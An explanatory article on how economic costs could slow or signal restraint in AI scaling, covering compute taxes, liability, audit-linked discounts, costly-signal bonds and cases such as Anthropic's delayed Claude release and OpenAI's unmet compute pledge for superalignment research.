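# Economic costs as signals and restraints on AI scaling

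## What economic signalling means and where costs meet AI development

Economic signalling means conveying information through what people and firms pay. Economists use the phrase in two senses. With a price signal, a firm that faces a higher bill for an activity learns that the activity uses up something valuable or harms someone, and it has a reason to do less of it. With a costly signal, a company takes on an expense that an insincere company would find too high, which gives outsiders some reason to believe its promises.

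Both senses come up in the debate over how fast artificial intelligence should advance. Companies have made AI systems more capable largely by scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute") to train models and do the research behind them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Some people who fear that safety work cannot keep up want governments to impose a cost on compute, or on deploying finished models, so that frontier developers (the companies training the most capable models or ones close to them) slow down or take more care. Others look to costs that developers take on voluntarily.

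### Externalities, charges and caps

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who neither agreed to it nor are paid for it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from household electricity bills. A utility must plan its grid around the power it expects new data centres to need. If they draw less than forecast, the utility may, with its regulator's approval, recover the money from other customers, so a family's bill goes up even though it uses no more electricity. In central Ohio, where data centres cluster, the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

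Only part of such an increase is strictly an externality. When more buyers compete for the same electricity, its price rises for everyone, and economists mostly regard that as a market working normally. The unused grid upgrade is a clearer example of an externality, because households pay for something that someone else requested.

A corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian tax after the British economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax or fee meant to make the payer take the externality into account. Suppose an extra block of data-centre capacity costs its owner $100, earns the owner $120 and adds $30 to the neighbours' bills. The owner gains $20 and builds it, although the full cost of $130 exceeds the benefit. With a $30 charge, the owner would lose $10 and so would drop the plan. If the block earned $150, the owner would pay the charge and build anyway, which by Pigou's reasoning is the right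 outcome because the benefit covers everyone's costs. The scheme depends on somebody knowing that the harm is $30. A utility can work that out roughly from its accounts, but there are no such accounts for the risk that people lose control of a powerful AI system.

A regulatory fee is a payment by regulated firms that funds their own oversight. Its size depends on the regulator's budget, so it can fund that oversight even if it is far too small to change anyone's behaviour. Faivre and Cen list funding AI oversight as one of their main reasons for taxing the industry, along with correcting harm and spreading AI's costs and gains more evenly. One tax might serve all these purposes, but the rate that suits one may not suit the others.

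Any charge needs a tax base, the quantity that the authority measures to work out what each firm owes. For AI, the candidates include chips, electricity and tokens, the units of text or data that a model processes and that sellers commonly bill for. The choice of base affects how firms respond. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity use gives a data-centre operator a reason to use less electricity, while a tax on the capacity it reserves gives it a reason to keep its demand steady. The choice also depends on what is practical to measure. Utilities already meter electricity, but no meter separates the electricity used for AI from what a data centre uses for everything else.

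Under a cap, the government sets a legal limit on quantity but not the cost to firms, whereas under a charge it sets a price and firms decide how much to use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, considers a cap of 15% on the share of a company's compute that may go into making models more capable.

### Costs that speak for the payer

A brief on AI policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines the other sense of "signal". A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. A company sends such a signal if it publicly promises to test its models before release and would face embarrassment or worse for skipping the tests. The brief also includes large investments in testing facilities. These fit the definition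 less well, since the money is gone whether or not the company keeps its word, but they do show that the company was willing to spend it. In both cases, the cost has to weigh more heavily on an insincere company than on a sincere one, a condition that formal models of signalling make precise.

A cost can therefore be a price signal without being a costly signal, or the reverse. A compute tax that every developer must pay at the same rate may change what they all do, but it does not help outsiders tell which of them are careful. A developer that delays a profitable release for further testing may persuade outsiders of its good faith, but the delay does not change what its competitors pay for compute. A company that campaigns for a tax on its own compute might seem to combine both kinds of signal, at least if it does not expect the tax to hurt its rivals more.

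### What developers use compute for

In the simplest account, an AI model's life has two phases: development, in which a company designs and trains the model, and deployment, in which people use it. Development compute is used for more varied work than the word "training" suggests. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, while research compute runs the tests. The final training run, which produces the model that the company releases, comes only near the end.

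Final training runs make up a small share of what AI developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The share was about 10% for OpenAI in 2024 ($500 million of $5 billion), 12% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, and drops to about 12% without the Hailuo family. Even so, a charge or cap that applied only to final training runs would have missed more than three-quarters of research compute spending at each company.

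Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users or do work, takes most of the compute that research does not. Its share varies widely between companies and from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, with research taking more the year before. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that, by the company's own estimate, less than a third of that went to serving customers. Press figures that Epoch AI collected for Anthropic in 2025 ($4.1 billion for training models and an implied $2.7 billion for inference) suggest a customer share nearer 40%, though the two sets of figures may not count the same things.

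Safety work gets a small share of compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, and offered a snapshot of its own allocation. Safety research took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. This figure is the company's own estimate and covers only one week. The remaining compute includes smaller uses. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example of a developer's disclosure gives 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse and 7% to idle chips.

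All of these activities draw on the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this with an assumed starting split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so any compute added to safety has to come from one of the other two. He cites Anthropic's filing, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A flat charge on chips would therefore raise the price of an hour of safety research by as much as that of an hour of capability research. A government could exempt safety work, but it would first have to define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt a definition but concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless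 work as capabilities research than count some capabilities research as harmless.

### Why compute is a natural place to attach a cost

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle tax any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest to govern. People can copy and share data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. OpenAI's fleet, for example, drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates to the consumption of some 1.5 million American homes. Officials can also measure compute in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money. Only a few companies carry out the key steps in making advanced chips, such as design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet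 lithography that prints the finest circuits, so an authority could collect a charge from a short list of firms.

A charge on compute would be an imperfect way to target AI development. Its effect would depend partly on how compute is counted. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations, and a charge per chip-hour would fall harder on experimentation than a charge per operation. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, so a tax on chip owners would reach them only through the rent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half, so much of the money from a charge on every AI chip would come from other users. Sastry and colleagues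 add that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and that some dangerous models need little compute.

### Fixed, per-unit and rising costs

Two charges that raise the same revenue can affect developers very differently, depending on how the charge varies with use. A fixed cost, such as a flat licence fee, is the same for every firm. A per-unit cost is the same for every chip-hour, so the total grows in proportion to use. With a rising cost, the rate per chip-hour increases as a developer uses more.

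The table applies one invented example of each to two imaginary developers that pay $2 per chip-hour, a price within the range that Denain and Wu assume. The small developer uses 100 million chip-hours a year, which cost $200 million, close to what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year. The large one uses 10 billion chip-hours a year, which cost $20 billion and would require a little over a million chips running all year.

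| Annual charge | Small developer pays (share of compute bill) | Large developer pays (share of compute bill) | Extra charge for one more chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: $20 million per developer | $20 million (10%) | $20 million (0.1%) | Nothing |
| Per unit: $0.20 per chip-hour | $20 million (10%) | $2 billion (10%) | $0.20 for both |
| Rising: $0.10 per chip-hour up to 1 billion, $0.30 beyond | $10 million (5%) | $2.8 billion (14%) | $0.10 for the small developer, $0.30 for the large |

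The last column is relevant to scaling. A fixed charge can push a firm out of the market or keep it from entering, but it gives firms that stay no reason to use less compute. Once they have paid it, their next chip-hour costs the same as before. The per-unit charge raises the price of every chip-hour from $2.00 to $2.20 for both firms. The rising charge makes further growth most expensive for the large developer, but it also gives that developer a reason to split its work among several companies that each stay under the threshold.

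### Four positions

The debate has roughly four camps. The first would put a charge on compute or deployment so that developers account for the harm their scaling might do to others. The second wants developers to prove their intentions by accepting costs that a company with no real concern for safety would refuse. The third wants governments to limit quantities directly, such as the compute a developer may use for capability research. The fourth opposes any special charge on computing power and wants governments to address AI's harms, and raise any revenue they need, by other means.

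## The case for putting a price on scaling

People who favour a charge on scaling think AI developers bear too little of the harm their models could cause. Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists generally attend to the private return on their investments, so self-interest misdirects resources wherever that return differs from the return to society. A company that trains a more capable model keeps the revenue, but if the model later contributed to a catastrophe, most of the damage would fall on people who had no dealings with the company. Its managers may take the danger seriously and still do too little about it, because the company would suffer only a small part of the loss.

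Competition makes restraint harder still. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the AI labs' position a prisoner's dilemma (reported in Gilson 2026). In his account, each lab keeps racing because it expects the race to continue whether or not it slows down, and because it thinks it may be safer than its rivals. A charge that every lab had to pay would change the calculation for all of them at once, without any lab having to rely on the others' promises.

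### Pigou's rule

Under Pigou's rule, the charge on each unit of an activity should equal the harm that one more unit does to other people. Let B(q) be a developer's profit from using q units of compute, and H(q) the expected harm to everyone else. Without a charge, the developer expands until another unit adds nothing to its profit, where B′(q) = 0. Society would do better if the developer stopped earlier, at the quantity q* where one more unit adds as much profit as harm, so B′(q*) = H′(q*). A charge of t = H′(q*) per unit makes q* the developer's most profitable choice.

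The rule measures harm at q*, the level society would choose, rather than at the level the industry has already reached. This distinction matters when several developers are racing towards the same capability.

When harm is uncertain, the expected harm is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose a training run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 million. The rule would charge it the remaining $99 million, which other people bear.

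The table keeps the damage at $10 trillion and changes only the probability. The last column assumes that the run costs $500 million.

| Added chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's own expected loss | Correct charge | Charge as share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $0.1 million | $9.9 million | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1 million | $99 million | 20% |
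| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | $990 million | 198% |

If the probability is ten times higher, so is the charge. At the lowest probability the developer would barely notice the charge, and at the highest it would nearly triple the cost of the run. Nobody can tell these cases apart by experience, since even the most dangerous of the three runs would almost certainly end without a disaster.

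A supporter of charges can reply that charging nothing treats the external harm as zero, which is probably a bad estimate. If the true harm is $99 million, a charge of $30 million is too low but still brings the developer's costs closer to the full cost. The serious mistake would be to set the charge too high and stop runs whose benefits exceed their risks. This reply therefore supports a modest charge better than one high enough to slow the whole industry.

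### Why not wait and sue?

A government could avoid estimating the probability of harm if it let the courts make developers pay for the damage they cause. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, regards this as liability's main advantage. A court assesses only the harm that happened, whereas a tax authority has to estimate expected harm beforehand and cannot account for everything that affects it. In Shavell's analysis, liability also deters too little, because some of those who cause harm are never sued.

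If the developer in the example were sued and ordered to pay $10 trillion, the court could collect only $100 billion, or 1%. A stricter law would not help, because the company would have no more money to pay. The prospect of a lawsuit also would not lead it to take enough care beforehand, since a precaution that removed the whole risk would save it only $1 million in expected losses.

Shavell recommends using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax to cover what it misses. In the example, the tax would have to cover 99% of the expected harm, so the tax authority would again have to estimate a probability that it cannot observe. Governments have little experience of doing this. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability As Solutions to the Problem* points out that they have used corrective taxes mainly against pollution, which is far easier to measure.

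### Correcting harm, sharing gains and paying for oversight

A charge can be useful even if it does not match the harm exactly. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for an AI tax, and only one of them, correcting harm, requires a rate close to the marginal harm.

A firm can respond to a corrective tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something less harmful, or raising its prices. Faivre and Cen say a price rise can also be corrective, because customers then buy less. But when the harm comes from production itself and is hard to reverse, they would place the tax close to production. Their example is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards. If dangerous capabilities can do harm before a developer sells anything, as in an accident during research, the same reasoning supports taxing development rather than sales.

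For redistribution, the government can tax profits or other gains and give the money to people who bear AI's costs, such as workers who lose their jobs or residents with higher utility bills. Oversight would need much less money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research initiatives at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The $99 million charge on the one hypothetical training run would exceed that sum.

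Supporters also argue for taxes on practical grounds. Revenue authorities already know how to assess and audit companies, so a government would not have to build a new enforcement system. In the United States, Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A tax might therefore become law when a safety rule could not.

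Faivre and Cen are more cautious about catastrophic risk. They accept that it may be an externality, since the companies keep the gains from frontier development while society and future generations share the danger. They add that people live with fear and pay for precautions even if no catastrophe happens. But they describe the capabilities, probabilities and expected harms as inherently speculative, and suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the risks from large models. Such a tax would fall on the companies that gain most, but it would not price any particular harm, so a developer that made its next training run safer would owe just as much as before. They think the strongest case is for taxes aimed at specific harms, and they do not go as far as recommending a tax set to match the expected cost of catastrophe.

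### What is it worth to lower the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of safety rather than from what developers owe. American agencies that set safety policy value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per capita.

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and spending that reduces a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

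s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life compared with a year's consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v. Their product is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

The full calculation gives a much larger optimal amount, 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It assumes a 1% risk that would materialise in ten years, that money could at most halve this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the part that money can affect. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. In 33.1%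 of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. All these figures ignore the welfare of future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

The results depend heavily on how much safety a dollar can buy, which Jones assumes rather than measures. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the reducible risk. The model is stronger evidence that a small risk of extinction can justify a lot of spending than that any particular budget is right.

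The size of the disaster can matter as much as its probability. If the imaginary training run put the lives of all roughly 340 million Americans at risk, valued at $10 million each, the possible loss would be $3,400 trillion instead of $10 trillion. A 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of $34 billion, more than 300 times the $99 million charge. A finance ministry would have to decide which disaster to price before it could set a rate.

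Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do much of AI's computing, and use the money for safety research, but doesn't answer the question or propose a rate. Such a tax could discourage some scaling and pay for safety work, but it would raise far less than the spending that most of the simulations support. According to Gilson, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. If a large developer spent $40 billion a year on compute, a 10% charge would raise $4 billion a year from it, and raising $310 billion would take more than 75 companies of that size. A GPU tax could still greatly enlarge the field of safety research.

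### A tax that climbs with research compute

Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), proposes a tax on the compute that a company uses for research and development in a year, including failed runs. The tax would start only above a threshold, to spare small developers, and the rate on each additional unit of compute would rise steeply as the company approached a hard cap.

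Calero does not propose rates, but an invented schedule shows the effect. Calero would count arithmetic operations, but this example uses chip-hours to make the sums easier to follow. The first 1 billion chip-hours each year are free. After that, the rate on an extra chip-hour rises steadily, by 5 cents for every further billion. A developer that uses 10 billion chip-hours pays 45 cents on the last one and about $2 billion in total, which is 10% of its compute bill if chip-hours cost $2 each. If it doubles its use to 20 billion, it pays 95 cents on the last one, and its total tax more than quadruples to about $9 billion, or 23% of the bill.

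The argument for taxing research compute is that developers use it to find most of their better algorithms, so the tax would affect the speed of progress more directly than a charge on customers' use. A tax also lets a developer continue the work it values most and drop the rest. As AI becomes more profitable, companies will be willing to pay more for compute, so a tax creates less pressure than a fixed limit would. Calero acknowledges that this also makes the tax less effective at slowing progress. A harder problem is that the work developers value most may also be the most dangerous, such as using AI systems to speed up AI research, in which case the tax would stop safer projects instead.

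Calero intends the tax for harms that grow smoothly with AI's capabilities, such as social changes that people need time to adapt to, and not as the main defence against catastrophe. The cap is for dangers that may arrive suddenly. The authorities would raise a developer's cap if they approved its safety case, a documented argument that it can safely manage faster growth in capabilities. The developer would still owe the tax on any extra compute it used. This would give safety research commercial value, because it would allow a company to do more of the research that makes money.

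Calero is unsure whether slowing AI is or ever will be desirable, but wants governments to have adjustable tools ready in case it is.

### Charges that fall after an audit

All these schedules have a gap. Suppose, in the training-run example, that $20 million of extra testing and repairs would halve the chance of disaster. The developer and other people together would be $50 million better off in expectation, so the work is worth doing. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $500,000, so it will skip the work. A flat charge on compute does not change that decision, because the developer uses about as much compute and owes the same tax either way.

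Now suppose the charge falls from $99 million to $49.5 million once an auditor confirms the lower risk. The developer spends $20 million and saves $49.5 million in tax, so it does the work. The discount rewards the developer directly for reducing risk, whereas a plain compute charge can reduce risk only by making the developer use less compute.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reaches a similar view using Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model of developers competing to create a dangerous technology. The summary concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. But it presents the discount as a direction for further research, and the model's results concern price changes, not audits.

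*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a tax T = R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is a score for how far the system departs from what humanity wants. The score runs from 0 to 1, so a perfectly aligned system would owe nothing and a completely misaligned one would owe all its revenue. A system that earned $10 billion and scored 0.2 would owe $2 billion. The formula uses revenue as a stand-in for impact, which fails when a developer keeps a powerful model for its own research and earns nothing from it directly. The tax also needs a trustworthy value for M, and to calculate one, Konya and colleagues would first have to build a worldwide survey of human preferences.

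Any audit discount depends on the audit in the same way. Faivre and Cen warn that if exemptions depend on benchmark scores, companies may learn to pass the test while changing little about the risk. In the example, a developer would gain $49.5 million from a pass whether or not it had made the model safer. If it could produce a misleading pass for $5 million, the discount would reward that more than honest work. Until auditors can reliably catch such cases, a government would do better to keep the discount small.

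### The first model and the ones that follow

Carbon taxes work on the principle that each tonne does about as much harm as the next, but this may not be true of computing power. At an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax based on the amount of training data and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When they posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, but that the first company to train a new generation of model creates much of the danger by pushing the frontier forward. Companies that later build something similar add less, the commenter argued, so charging them $1 billion each would hardly affect the risk.

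The objection is right that a charge on compute can be the same for unequal risks. But compute can still be the right thing to charge for, because nobody knows in advance how much of it will produce a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability will appear somewhere between 10 and 20 billion chip-hours of research, with every point equally likely. Each extra billion in that range then has a 10% chance of producing it. The harm arrives in a single step, but the expected harm grows with each unit of compute, and a charge has to match the expected harm. Later models can also add to the harm, because each new developer with weak safeguards gives criminals another system to misuse.

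When companies are racing, a charge on scaling should follow Pigou's rule and measure harm at the level of activity society would choose, rather than at the level the race produces. Suppose two companies would reach the same capability in the same month. Given the race, each one's marginal harm is close to zero, because the other would get there anyway, and an official who used that measure would charge neither. But if society would prefer that neither company went ahead, the relevant harm is that of one company moving first while the other holds back, and both should face a charge based on the full amount of that harm.

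A tax rate that rises with compute partly answers the objection. Leading developers generally use the most compute, so they would pay the highest rates, while a small company that copied last year's results might stay under the threshold and pay nothing. But the tax depends on how much compute a company uses, not on whether it is breaking new ground, so a large company that spent heavily to catch up would pay as much as the pioneer had. The commenter suggested taxing only models with at least, say, 30% as many parameters as the most advanced one, and charging more the further a model is above that line. The threshold would then rise with the frontier, and followers who fell far enough behind would no longer owe the tax. The commenter still preferred a system of permits, reasoning that fewer than five companies probably had a realistic chance of winning the race, and that a government can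 deal with so few individually.

A steep schedule also works badly if the authorities misjudge where the danger begins. Sammet and Wale imagine a fee of $1 trillion on a model of the size that experts think necessary for human-level AI, which no company could afford. If somebody then discovers how to build it with half as many parameters, a fee proportional to size falls to $500 billion and still stops the project. A fee that rises steeply enough with size might fall to $1 million, and the developer could train the dangerous model almost untaxed. Sammet and Wale chose a proportional fee largely for this reason. Calero would adjust the schedule as evidence came in, but that protects people only if officials learn of the discovery before the developer has used it.

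## The case for costs as proof of intent

A charge on scaling depends on officials' estimates of risk, but officials know less than developers do about how carefully the developers work. Asking a developer doesn't help much, because a careless company can give the same assurances as a careful one. Supporters of costly signals look for an expense that would distinguish the two.

### Spence's model

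Economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when such a signal works. Employers in his model cannot tell productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Workers can buy any amount of education, which in the model teaches them nothing useful. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a productive worker, who finds studying easier, only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

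Either worker can raise their wage by 1 by getting the required level of education, y*. The less productive worker would pay y* for it, so won't get it if y* is above 1. The more productive worker would pay y*/2, so will get it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, and employers who expect educated workers to be more productive are right.

If education cost both workers the same, either both would buy it or neither would, and employers would learn nothing. When sincere and insincere people gain equally from being believed, a cost separates them only if it is higher for the insincere. When their gains differ, separation depends on each group's cost compared with its own gain.

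Spence's signals can also be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 units of education sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. Suppose three-quarters of workers are productive. If employers ignored education and paid everyone the average productivity, each worker would get 1.75. With signalling, productive workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education and the others get 1, so everyone is worse off. A costly safety signal has the same drawback unless the spending is useful in itself or the trust it creates is worth more than the cost.

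### A bond that careless developers won't post

Suppose being trusted is worth $100 million to an AI developer, perhaps because regulators approve its models sooner. Outsiders cannot see how careful it is, but an auditor will test its safeguards later. A careful developer fails the audit 5% of the time, through bad luck or the auditor's mistakes, and a careless one fails 40% of the time. Outsiders trust any developer that posts a bond, a deposit it gets back if it passes the audit and loses if it fails. For simplicity, the developer receives the full $100 million benefit before the audit.

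| Bond | Careful developer's expected gain | Careless developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $95 million | $60 million |
| $500 million | $75 million | –$100 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | –$300 million |
| $2.5 billion | –$25 million | –$900 million |

The careless developer gains from posting a bond only if 40% of it is less than $100 million, so it refuses any bond above $250 million. The careful developer accepts anything below $2 billion. Between those amounts, only the careful developer posts. If V is the value of being trusted and p is each developer's chance of failing, the bond B has to satisfy

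V / p(careless) < B < V / p(careful)

The best choice is a bond just above $250 million, which excludes the careless developer and costs the careful one about $12.5 million in expectation. A bond near $2 billion would cost the careful developer almost as much as being trusted is worth. Regulators already use a similar tool in mining, where companies post reclamation bonds that they can lose if they fail to restore the land.

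If only careful developers post bonds, every developer that forfeits one was careful but unlucky. The authority still has to keep the money, because if it returned bonds to developers that seemed to have meant well, careless developers would post them too and hope to get them back.

The size of the bond also depends on how well the auditor can tell the two developers apart. If the careless one learns to prepare for the test and cuts its failure rate to 10%, the bond must exceed $1 billion. At 5%, no bond will work. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains that good evidence is hard to produce because AI systems have many uses and the information that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He suggests neutral auditors who can vouch for a claim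 without publishing the evidence, and an international system that pays whistleblowers for exposing false claims. In the example, whistleblowers would raise the careless developer's chance of losing its deposit, so a smaller bond would be enough.

If a government required every developer to post the bond, posting it would reveal nothing, but the bond would still affect behaviour. With $1 billion at stake, a careless developer could save $350 million in expected losses by becoming careful, so it would spend up to that much on better safeguards.

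Unlike the bond, a flat fee that nobody gets back could not attract the careful developer alone, because it costs both developers the same and being trusted is worth the same to both. At $60 million, both would pay and come out $40 million ahead, while at $120 million neither would pay. If they differ in wealth, payment shows only who can afford the fee. A careful start-up with $50 million and no access to credit could not pay the $60 million fee, but a careless large company could, so outsiders who trusted whoever paid would trust the wrong company. The start-up could not deposit $250 million for the bond either, though an insurer that had examined its safeguards might guarantee the bond for a premium.

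### Four kinds of cost

Much of the work on costly signals since Spence concerns states that want others to believe their threats and promises. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two mechanisms, tying hands and sunk costs. Kai Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs in 2021. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in the 2023 CSET brief. The examples in the table come from that brief.

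| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continued accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in more interpretable models |

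The bond is a reducible cost and the flat fee is a sunk cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce the government's losses if war comes, so their net cost is lower for a government that really is willing to fight.

Interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect, can play the same role. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on making its models more interpretable. A careful developer recovers $50 million because its later safety tests become cheaper, so its net cost is $10 million. A careless developer never planned to run those tests, so it recovers nothing. If being trusted is worth $40 million, only the careful developer makes the investment. A $60 million donation to a university would not distinguish the two, because neither would get any of it back.

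Tying hands is the cheapest mechanism for a company that keeps its word, because such a company pays nothing. But it works only if outsiders can recognise a broken promise and care enough to punish it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal implies. Rosenstock also describes a dilemma in which a company can send a cheap signal without changing its behaviour much, but an expensive one may leave it unable to compete.

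### Promises between rival states

Signals are harder to make credible when the sender might become too powerful to punish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If they aren't convinced, they might attack before the United States gains an overwhelming advantage.

Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs would do little to reassure rivals of the United States. A restrained United States would pay these costs to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would too, and it has more to gain because it could then dominate those rivals. The bond example shows how unequal rewards can defeat a signal. Suppose being trusted is still worth $100 million to the careful developer but is worth $1 billion to the careless one. The careful developer still refuses any bond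 above $2 billion, but the careless one now accepts bonds of up to $2.5 billion, so it would accept any bond the careful one would. Once being trusted is worth at least eight times as much to the careless developer, no bond can distinguish the two.

Tying hands is vulnerable to what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe to a country today may seem trivial once it has far more wealth and power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. A bond can also become too small. If the value of being trusted rises from $100 million to $1 billion while the bond stays at $1 billion, a careless developer expects to forfeit only $400 million and so profits from posting it.

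Intentions can also change, which is known as the type shift problem. A new government may not share its predecessor's restraint, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination looks achievable. Even an honest signal of what leaders want today cannot show what they or their successors will want later. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy would help a little because it renews the reassurance, even though private assurances cost almost nothing.

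They consider reducible costs more promising. The United States might put assets in escrow, to be returned if it kept its promise and forfeited if it broke it. This would not depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish a broken promise, but the assets might have to be enormous, and there is little precedent for this.

A more ambitious option is to make the feared action impossible, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help threaten another country. Developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals. It would also be very hard for rivals to verify that known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed.

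Even so, Patell and Guest still see some hope for restraint. Rivals may doubt that AI could give anyone an overwhelming advantage, or that the United States would abuse it, in which case they might need only modest reassurance until they caught up. Several imperfect measures together could be enough to keep them from starting a war. Reassuring people about a company is easier in one respect, because governments and courts can usually still punish a company that breaks its word, if they learn about it and have the power to act.

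### What happened when developers took on costs

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had an early version of Claude but chose not to release it. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to make such systems safe. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he added that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

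Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost, because the company gave up future revenue that it could not recover. The loss suggests that Anthropic was willing to put caution ahead of growth. But outsiders could not easily tell how much revenue it had given up, or whether caution was the reason. A company with an unreliable product, or too few chips to serve the public, would also have reason to wait and would lose less by doing so. For the delay to prove caution, outsiders would have to know that Claude was ready and likely to sell. Amodei's account helps on that point, but he gave it years later, and his own sincerity was in question.

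Anthropic's delay also did little to stop the race it was meant to avoid, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful the models were. Those companies could learn something about Anthropic from its restraint, but it did not reduce what they could gain by going first.

OpenAI's best-known promise was easy to state but hard to check. In July 2023, it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the work. According to Fortune (2024), about six people familiar with the team said that OpenAI never delivered the promised share, and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips even though the team's total compute never came close to 20%. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report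 that the team received around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

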